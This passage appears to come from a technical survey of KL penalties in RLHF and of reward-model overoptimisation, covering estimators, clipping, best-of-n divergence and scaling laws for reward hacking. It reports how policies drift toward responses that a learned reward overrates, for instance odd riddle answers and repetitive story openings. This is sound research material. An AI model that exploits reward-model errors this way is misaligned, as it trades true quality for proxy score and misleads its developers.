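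Suppose a policy gives C half the time and keeps A and B in their original proportions. Its reverse KL is 2.76 nats and its forward KL is 0.69. If C were a million times rarer under the base policy, the reverse KL would be 9.7 nats, but the forward KL would still be 0.69. Reverse KL suits this problem better because it keeps rising as the policy moves to responses that the reward model is less likely to have seen.

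The optimal policies differ too. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the optimum under a forward penalty as

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\lambda - \hat r(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number above every learned reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, this policy gives C 65% of the time, against 1.7% under the reverse penalty. The same $\beta$ need not mean the same strictness for both penalties, so a fairer comparison raises $\beta$ until C is about equally rare under each. The forward penalty then needs a $\beta$ of about 3, at which the policy gives B only 14% of the time, against 23% under the reverse penalty. For the same protection against C, the forward penalty gives up more of the real improvement.

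### Small changes at each step add up

So far the example has treated a whole response as one choice, but a trajectory usually consists of many. Let $s_t$ be the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action. The probability of a trajectory under $\pi$ is

$$P_\pi(\text{trajectory}) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The environment determines the starting situation and the transitions $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which are the same whichever policy is acting. They cancel when we divide by the probability of the same trajectory under $\pi_0$, so the log-ratio for the trajectory is just the sum of the log-ratios for its actions. Averaging over the fine-tuned policy's trajectories gives the chain rule:

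$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{trajectory}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

For a language model, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the transition appends the chosen token. The expectation is over states the fine-tuned policy reaches, including ones the base policy would almost never reach.

A policy can change very little at each step and still end up far from the base policy over a whole trajectory. Suppose it makes 1,000 choices and diverges by 0.01 nats at each, which is about the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time. The total divergence is 10 nats, so the average log-ratio of its trajectories is 10. A trajectory with that log-ratio is about 22,000 times as probable under the fine-tuned policy as under the base policy. With the same change at each step,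 the total over 100 steps would be only 1 nat.

Divergence figures are hard to interpret without the length of the trajectory. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats when the policy generated only 24 tokens. That is a third of a nat per token, far more than in the example above, although the totals are similar.

### Applying the penalty during training

Nobody can add up the divergence over every possible response. Developers instead sample responses from the current policy, compute $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ for each, and average. Both models report the probability of every token they process, so this takes one extra pass of the response through the base policy. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted the sampled log-ratio from the learned reward:

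$$R(x, y) = \hat r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Implementations usually split the penalty into one term for each token. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) explains that they use only the sampled token because using the full distribution over next tokens takes too much memory.

The log-ratio of a single sample can be negative even though the KL divergence never is. In the policy for $\beta = 1$ above, A is less common than under the base policy, so the samples of A, three-quarters of the total, have a log-ratio of −0.17. The samples of B and C have log-ratios of 0.83 and 2.83, and the average over all samples is 0.10. AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating RLHF, replaces negative log-ratios with zero, which reduces noise but biases the estimate. Here, that would raise the average to 0.23.

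Developers must also choose $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes reached quite different divergences, which made the results hard to compare. In some experiments they chose a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ to hold the policy there:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

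Here $e_t$ is the relative distance from the KL target, not reward error. If the target is 8 nats and the policy's KL divergence from the base policy is 12 nats, the relative distance is 0.5. The clip reduces this to 0.2, and $\beta$ rises by 2%. At that maximum rate, $\beta$ takes 35 updates to double.

A target also removes the problem of reward scale, because the controller will eventually compensate if someone doubles all the scores. But it adjusts $\beta$ only in response to the divergence. In the three-response example, a target of 1.2 nats leads to $\beta = 0.5$, at which C makes up a fifth of the responses, and the controller would hold the policy there whether or not C's score was accurate.

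PPO also clips the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and those of the policy that generated the latest batch of responses. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues) distinguishes this clipping, which keeps optimisation stable, from the penalty towards $\pi_0$, which limits the exploitation of reward errors. Clipping alone can't limit that exploitation, because many small updates can still move the policy far from $\pi_0$.

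### Estimators and their gradients

The plain log-ratio is a noisy estimate of the divergence, and researchers often use one of two alternatives that John Schulman described in a 2020 blog post. For a sampled response or token, the three estimators are

$$k_1 = \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}, \qquad k_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^2, \qquad k_3 = \frac{\pi_0}{\pi} - 1 + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}$$

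Averaged over the current policy's samples, $k_1$ and $k_3$ both equal the divergence, whereas $k_2$ only approximates it. Unlike $k_1$, $k_3$ is never negative, and it usually varies less from sample to sample, so it seems to be the best choice for estimating the divergence's value. Training also needs the divergence's gradient, which is how the divergence changes with the policy's parameters, and an accurate estimate of the value does not automatically give an accurate estimate of the gradient.

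The reason is that changing the parameters has two effects. It changes the value of $k$ for each response, and it changes how often the policy gives that response:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k\,\nabla \log \pi]$$

Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, and the algorithm then uses only the term $\mathbb{E}_\pi[k\,\nabla\log\pi]$. They can also add the estimate to the loss. The software that differentiates the loss treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it computes only $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k]$. Adding the estimate to the loss became popular with GRPO, an algorithm that scores several responses to a prompt relative to one another and uses $k_3$ as the estimate.

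In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) derived the gradient for four combinations and tested each one. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimator | Where it goes | Expected gradient | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Reward | Correct for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_0)$ | Stable |
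| $k_1$ | Loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| $k_3$ | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| $k_3$ | Loss | That of a forward KL at each token | Stable |

With $k_1$ in the loss, the penalty's gradient is zero on average, so it adds noise without holding the policy back. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, where training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with $k_1$ in the loss was almost indistinguishable from training it with no penalty. Like Tang and Munos, they also showed that $k_2$ in the loss gives the correct gradient, even though $k_2$ is a biased estimate of the divergence.

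The popular choice, $k_3$ in the loss, restrains the policy but replaces the reverse KL with the forward KL. If we treat a whole response as a single choice, this leads to the optimum with $\lambda$ given above, in which C was so common. Liu and colleagues compared how strongly each method pushes back on a response. The correct coefficient is $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, while $k_3$ in the loss gives $1 - \pi_0/\pi$. These are 2.3 and 0.9 for a response that has become ten times more common, and 6.9 and 0.999 for one that has become a thousand times more common. Because the $k_3$ coefficient stays below 1 while the correct one keeps growing, it is weakest relative to the correct one on responses that have gone from rare to common, which are the most likely to have wrong scores.

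This may matter less than it appears, because GRPO applies the penalty to individual tokens, and most of their ratios are closer to 1. When a token has become 10% more probable, the coefficients are 0.095 and 0.091. Tang and Munos also point out that penalties computed separately for each token miss part of the gradient even when each is correct, because the choice of one token affects the divergence at later tokens. With $k_3$ in the loss, the summed per-token gradients do not match the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

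In Liu and colleagues' experiment, $k_2$ in the loss kept the policy closer to the base policy than $k_3$ did at the same $\beta$. Shah and colleagues found that $k_1$ in the reward gave better final models than $k_3$ in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions unlike the training data, while Llama's gains were 16% and 4%. All these runs used rules to check the answers, so they are evidence about accuracy and stability, but only indirect evidence about how well each method protects against errors in a learned reward.

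The correct gradients also require samples from the current policy. In practice, training often makes several updates on one batch, or generates responses with a copy of the policy that is a few updates old. Shah and colleagues note that all four combinations are then biased. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that $k_2$ also becomes biased, though generally less than the others. Reweighting the samples can correct the bias, but Liu and colleagues found that implementations with the penalty in the loss commonly omit this step.

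### Clipping the log-ratios

A few responses with extreme log-ratios can dominate the average penalty and make training unstable. Some implementations therefore clip each log-ratio to lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analysed the effect of this, along with the separate error from using a reward model on a shifted distribution. Write $\ell$ for the exact log-ratio of a response. For a given policy, clipping changes the value of the objective by at most

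$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\max(|\ell(y)| - \tau,\, 0)\big]$$

Clipping biases the KL penalty by $\beta$ times the average amount it removes. More samples do not reduce this bias, because clipping changes the training objective.

How much clipping changes the penalty depends on the policy, and the change can be large for the policies that the penalty should prevent. In the example with $\beta = 1$ and $\tau = 2$, a policy that always gives C has a log-ratio of 6.9, so its exact objective is 3 − 6.9 = −3.9, well below the best achievable value of 0.17. With clipping, the penalty is only 2 and the objective is 1. Once the policy gives C about seven times as often as the base policy does, giving it more often doesn't raise the penalty on each sample. The policy that maximises the clipped objective gives C about 84% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the exact objective.

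Tang and colleagues also derive a rule for choosing $\tau$. A low threshold reduces sampling noise but adds bias, and their rule balances the two by clipping a share of the responses that shrinks as the number of samples grows. With four responses per prompt and 95% confidence, the rule clips about 14% of responses for 1,000 prompts and about 1.4% for 100,000. The rule minimises a bound on the error in evaluating a fixed policy. It does not ensure that optimising the clipped objective is safe, because the clipped responses include those that have become much more common.

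### Current use of the penalty

Recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in where the reward comes from. Researchers who train against a learned reward model still normally use the penalty. Hamidieh and colleagues trained policies with PPO on four collections of reward models and put the penalty in the reward each time. They used GRPO with the penalty in the loss when a program computed the reward from the text, and GRPO with the penalty in the reward for mathematics and tool use. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the penalty built in because it starts from the same formula for the optimal policy.

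It is harder to tell whether the developers of large commercial models use the penalty. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the algorithms behind several model families, including GRPO for DeepSeek R1, a variant called GSPO for Qwen3, and DPO for Llama 4 and Phi 4. But developers using GRPO or GSPO can set $\beta$ to zero, so knowing the algorithm isn't enough to tell whether a particular run used the penalty.

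Several recipes for training models to reason have dropped the KL penalty. The best known is *DAPO* (2025), by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, which rewards answers that pass a rule-based check. They argued that a model learning to produce long chains of reasoning can diverge far from its initial state, so there is no need to hold it close. Other researchers have weakened the penalty to encourage exploration of solutions that the base policy would rarely try. Shah and colleagues also found that, in their stable configurations, smaller values of the penalty coefficient $\beta$ gave higher accuracy. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the base policy.

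These reasons are much weaker when the reward is learned. A program that compares an answer with the known solution applies the same test however unusual the reasoning behind the answer, so its accuracy does not depend on staying near $\pi_0$. (Such checks have flaws, but not ones that come from training on another policy's responses.) A reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from $\pi_0$, so exploration will find more overrated responses as well as more good ones. Dropping the penalty saves the same amount of memory in both cases, but with a learned reward it also removes a safeguard.

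The case for dropping the penalty is not settled, even with rule-checked rewards. *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) kept the penalty for long training runs and avoided the resulting loss of performance by periodically updating the reference policy. Shah and colleagues found that a very small penalty, with $\beta = 0.005$, stabilised training when responses came from outdated copies of the policy. Those runs used a rule-based reward, so the penalty helped by steadying optimisation, not by preventing reward model errors.

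## How true reward changes as the policy moves away from the base policy

The KL penalty lets developers limit how far a policy moves from the base policy, but they still have to decide how far to let it move. In the three-response example, the true rewards are known, so the best distance can be calculated. The optimal policy's true reward peaks at about 0.25, at 0.4 nats from the base policy, and then falls. Nobody knows the true rewards for a real language model, so researchers have to measure how true reward changes with distance.

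### A gold reward model in place of people

Measuring the curve with people is expensive, partly because the differences are often small. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by treating one large reward model as the truth. Ouyang and colleagues had fitted this six-billion-parameter "gold" model to human comparisons. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses from the initial policy, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for validation and fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the rest. They then optimised policies against the small models and scored the results with the gold model.

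The labels in this design are correct by definition, so any gap between the learned reward and the gold reward is error in the learned reward. Gold scores are also easy to obtain, so researchers can measure the gap at as many points as they like.

The design leaves out mistakes in human judgement, such as the labelers' preference for copied sentences in Ziegler and colleagues' summaries. It can also miss errors that the small models share with the gold model. Both were GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models might limit how well the results apply to people.

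The gold model can also be wrong about unusual text. For the test question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", it gave the usual answer, "A sponge", a score of 0.48. It gave 0.55 to an odd sentence about potholes as structural vulnerabilities, which a small reward model had picked out of 30,000 responses.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* gives a more serious example. Its gold evaluator, a 32-billion-parameter model, agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories. In one run, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line. Human readers would probably have lowered their ratings for this repetition sooner than the gold evaluator did.

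### Best-of-n and its divergence

Gao and colleagues optimised against the learned reward using PPO and best-of-n. They switched off PPO's KL penalty in all but one set of experiments. Best-of-n needs no training, and there is a convenient formula for its KL divergence.

To derive the formula, rank the base policy's responses by learned reward, and let $u$ be the share that rank below a given response. For a single random response, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $n u^{n-1}$. The log-ratio of the two densities is therefore $\log n + (n-1)\log u$, and $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of $n$, which gives

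$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The reverse KL for best-of-$n$ sampling is 1.4 nats for $n = 10$, 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 nats for $n = 60{,}000$. The forward KL can reach $n - 1 - \log n$, by the formula in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). For $n = 1{,}000$ this is 992 nats, because best-of-1,000 almost never gives the low-ranked responses that make up most of the base policy's output.

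Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula for the reverse KL, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The formula's derivation assumes that the same response is unlikely to come up twice among the $n$ samples. With only two possible responses, equally likely, the true divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. If no response has a base probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. This error is negligible for long responses, because each is extremely improbable, but it may not be for answers of a word or two.

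The three-response example has very likely responses, so the formula is noticeably too high there.

| $n$ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | KL (nats) | KL by the formula | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.641 | 0.010 | 0.89 | 1.40 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 38 | 0.018 | 0.944 | 0.037 | 2.19 | 2.66 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
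| 100 | 0.000 | 0.905 | 0.095 | 2.44 | 3.62 | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.368 | 0.632 | 4.56 | 5.91 | 2.26 | −0.26 |

At first, drawing more samples makes it more likely that B is among them. True reward is highest at $n = 38$. Beyond that, extra samples mainly make C more likely to appear, and C is selected whenever it does.

### The shape of the curves

Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they averaged over many prompts. They wrote $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, set the initial policy's gold reward to zero, and fitted

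$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The constants $\beta_{\text{bon}}$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ come from fitting the curves and have nothing to do with the KL coefficient $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimisation pays off at the start, and the fitted $\beta$ how quickly the benefit wears out.

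Setting each derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, $\alpha_{\text{bon}} - 2\beta_{\text{bon}}d = 0$, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2}{4\beta_{\text{bon}}}$$

For reinforcement learning, $\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d - \beta_{\text{RL}} = 0$, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{RL}}}{\beta_{\text{RL}}} - 1\right), \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \beta_{\text{RL}}\,d_{\text{peak}}$$

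The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at $e$ times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. Beyond these points, the gold model scores the policy below the base policy. The learned reward keeps rising roughly in proportion to $d$, so the peak can't be detected from it.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. It implies an infinitely steep rise at $d = 0$, which cannot be right, but the researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed another constant.

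These results are also averages across prompts, so a developer can't find the peak by watching a handful of them. On the riddle, for example, the gold score of the selected answer rose to 0.48 at $n = 10$, fell to −0.34 at $n = 100$ and rose again to 0.55 at $n = 30{,}000$.

### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger reward models gave higher peaks in true reward. With 90,000 training comparisons and a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, the fitted constants changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with reward model size. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ could stay the same for every size, and only $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ fell as size increased. With a larger reward model, true reward therefore rose at about the same rate at first but kept rising farther from the base policy.

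More comparisons also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no equally clean pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

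When the researchers compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between learned and gold reward was nearly the same. This result is more surprising, because one might expect a larger policy to find the reward model's errors sooner. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. The researchers acknowledge that two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

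*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports less reassuring results for four policy sizes. With a four-billion-parameter judge that reasons before giving a verdict, the two smallest policies reached their best gold ratings near the end of about 460 training steps. The four-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the eight-billion-parameter policy around step 130. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a larger policy may cover the same KL in fewer steps. But if a developer trains for a fixed number of steps, the larger policy would start to get worse first.

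### Equal divergence does not mean equal optimisation

Reinforcement learning reached the same gold reward as best-of-n only at a much higher KL divergence from the base policy, and its gold reward also started to fall at a higher KL. A safe KL limit for one method therefore cannot be inferred from a safe limit for the other.

Gao and colleagues explain why KL is a poor scale for comparing best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. Some changes to a policy, such as preferring one synonym to another, add to the KL without affecting gold or learned reward. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. When the researchers plotted gold reward against learned reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

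The three-response example shows how large the difference can be. Best-of-13 has a divergence of 1.18 nats and a true reward of 0.72. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.5$ has almost the same divergence, 1.20 nats, but a true reward of only 0.16. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it chooses C equally often whether C scores 1.1 or 3. The penalised policy responds to the size of C's lead and produces C a fifth of the time. With an accurate reward model, the penalised policy would have the higher true reward, because it has the highest learned reward possible at its divergence.

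### The KL penalty as early stopping

In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the coefficient of the KL penalty. At a given KL distance from the base policy, the penalty increased the learned reward but did not measurably increase gold reward. It made the policy settle closer to the base policy, as stopping the run early would have done.

An idealised calculation shows why a KL penalty can have the same effect as early stopping. Suppose each training step multiplies the probability of every response by $\exp(\eta\,\hat r(y))$, for some small $\eta$, and rescales the total to 1. After $t$ steps with no penalty, the policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\exp(t\eta\,\hat r(y))$. This is exactly the optimal policy for a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta = 1/(t\eta)$. Unpenalised training therefore passes through every penalised optimum in turn, so choosing $\beta$ is the same as choosing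 when to stop.

PPO does not follow this path exactly, so the equivalence has to be tested empirically. The researchers caution that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's limit on each update also slowed the growth of the KL divergence, even without an explicit penalty.

A later experiment suggests that the form of the penalty can matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a fixed penalty with two ways of relaxing it. One weakens the penalty in each round of training. The other keeps its strength but resets the reference policy to the current policy at the start of each round. If every round converges, the two have the same optimal policies. Weakening the penalty did notably better than leaving it fixed, and resetting the reference did better still. The paper's explanation is that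 the reset penalty keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model had already proved reliable, which would mean that the penalty does more than set a stopping point.

If the penalty is only a form of early stopping, it is still useful because optimization has to stop before true reward declines, but it cannot raise the peak true reward.

### What noise can and cannot explain

Some of the gap between learned and gold reward would appear even if the reward model were equally accurate everywhere. Suppose that the true reward has mean $\mu$, that the error is independent of it with mean zero, and that both are normally distributed. Among responses with learned reward $x$, the average true reward is

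$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid \hat r = x] = \mu + (x - \mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If the error varies as much as the true reward, half of any apparent improvement is real, as with the 1,000 rare responses earlier. The fraction is smaller for a noisier reward model, but under these assumptions a higher learned reward always means a higher expected true reward.

The measured curves do turn down, so at least one assumption must be false. The errors may have heavy tails, in which case even independent noise can cancel the gains. Or the errors may depend on the response, growing as the policy leaves the reward model's training distribution. Gao and colleagues expect the second explanation to account for most of the decline. They give the example of a reward model that learns from ordinary responses that longer answers are better, and keeps rewarding length after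 it stops helping. They attribute the slower rise of gold reward than learned reward from the start to noise, and the fitted $\beta$ to distribution shift. This is an interpretation of the curves, as they ran no experiment that separates the two effects.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) starts with a known gold reward, distorts it in a chosen region, and computes exactly how a policy optimised against the distorted version would perform. When the errors fall among the best responses, the win rate looks acceptable at small KL divergence from the base policy but collapses as the divergence grows. If the distorted reward reverses the ranking of the worst responses but is correct elsewhere, it can still guide training well. Good responses are usually rare in the base policy's samples, so the region where errors matter most has the fewest comparisons.

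The distinction has a practical consequence for collecting new labels. Suppose that developers cover the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and fit a new reward model at the start of each one. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d) + \beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$$

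The extra rounds add $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$, which offsets part of the loss from distribution shift, but they do not change the $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ term or its loss from noise. The formula must fail for large $k$, because it implies that reward grows without limit as rounds are added.

### Other methods and settings

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether the same curves appear in methods that don't use a separate reward model. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same quantities. They used seven penalty strengths for each and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

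For all three methods, performance rose and then fell as the KL grew. When the penalty was weak, the best results often came after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest policy's performance declined almost immediately, while the largest policy's showed little or no decline under IPO. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about as well, so the results support a rise and fall in performance without favoring either formula.

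The decline needs a different explanation for DPO, since no reward model scores unfamiliar text during training. DPO treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the reward, and its loss depends only on the difference in this quantity between the two responses in each comparison. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a prompt with three responses, where two people disagree about which of the first two is better. The loss is lowest when the first two are equally likely relative to the base policy. A policy that splits its probability between them meets this condition, but so does one that nearly always gives the third response, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data and made the sequences in the data less likely. The policy itself defines the reward in these methods, so an error about unseen responses directly changes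 behaviour.

*RePO* (2025) reports a similar fit for a method that does not use the base policy during training. Because there is no KL to measure, the paper uses the average gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses as the distance.

Best-of-n has shown the same pattern more recently. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that true reward rises and then falls as $n$ increases. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the candidates are robot actions, and selection favours overrated ones more as the number of candidates grows. Choosing at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen, helped only modestly at 75 candidates, and no single setting was best for both safety and task completion. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that this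 kind of weighted random choice helps language models most when the reward model is poor.

True reward does not always rise and then fall as selection becomes stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible shapes: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and an immediate fall. If the reward model in the three-response example scored C at 0.5, below B, true reward under best-of-n would rise with every increase in $n$.

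Training may also end before the policy reaches the point where true reward starts to fall. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the weakest of five DPO penalties gave the best gold ratings, peaking at 1,122 points, compared with 357 for the strongest. The recorded KL at these peaks was 0.9 and 0.06 nats, respectively. The paper smoothed these figures and does not claim a precise relationship, but they are small enough that the runs may never have reached that point.

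### How far a policy can move with a given amount of data

Gao and colleagues left open how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

If the budget $K$ is much smaller than $\log M$, the policy could still improve by moving further, whereas a much larger budget risks overoptimisation for no gain. The budget should therefore grow like $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify at most about 2.3 more nats.

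They derive this from a simple selection problem. Each possible response has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For each prompt, a random fraction $p$ of the responses is admissible. The base policy chooses among these independently of their rewards, so its average reward is $\mu$. The new policy chooses using the $M$ comparisons. Its average gain $\Delta$ cannot exceed either of two limits.

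One limit comes from the KL budget. A general inequality bounds the average of any quantity under the new policy by the KL plus the logarithm of its average exponential under the base policy. Applied to $t$ times the gain, for any $t > 0$, this gives

$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This accounts for the square root in the early part of the measured curves. Aminian and colleagues give a similar limit of $R_{\max}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ for rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, so the square root does not depend on the rewards being normally distributed.

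The other limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are admissible for a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than to pick the best of the responses it knows about, and the expected maximum of $N$ normal variables is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. Together, the two limits give

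$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this limit by comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which reveals their full ranking. The gain then depends on $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$, which grows half as fast as $\log(pM)$. For large budgets and datasets, the achievable gain is therefore within a factor of $\sqrt 2$ of the limit. The result also holds for noisy Bradley–Terry labels.

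A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the researchers fitted reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They applied best-of-$n$ to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold reward that each reward model reached at any $n$. They also weighted the same responses by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$, which approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

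The peaks closely fit a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 97–99% when the labels were free of noise. For the smallest reward model, straight lines in $\sqrt M$ and $M$ had an $R^2$ of only 80% and 57%. Adding data therefore raised the peaks only slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a factor of 500, increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

The evidence for the square root in particular is weaker. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 99.0% against 99.2%. When the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, the $R^2$ of the square-root form fell to about 95–96%, and $\log M$ fitted the smallest model marginally better. The square root did fit the larger reward models better when the labels were clean.

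The assumptions of the selection problem are only partly realistic. The researchers examined gold scores for four prompts, and none were exactly normally distributed. All four distributions were skewed towards low scores, which usually means that outstanding responses are rarer than a normal distribution predicts. The independence assumption is less realistic. In the selection problem, a comparison gives no information about other responses, but every test response was new to the reward models, so all of their success came from generalisation, which the theory represents only through the fraction $p$. The good fit therefore supports the formula more than the explanation behind it.

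The theory also predicts that moving further from the base policy never lowers the expected gold reward, because it assumes a reward model that gives each response the best possible estimate of its reward from the data. In the theory, a budget beyond $\log(pM)$ brings no gain, and it becomes harmful only with the imperfect reward models that developers have.

The experiment tested how the height of the peak depends on $M$ but did not fit a formula to the KL at which the peak occurs, so the rule for setting the budget is an inference from the theory. The researchers also trained no policies. Every response they scored was a sample from the base policy, and reweighting 8,192 samples can produce a divergence of at most about 9 nats from a uniform choice among them. By comparison, Stiennon and colleagues' final summarisation policy was 18 nats from its base policy.

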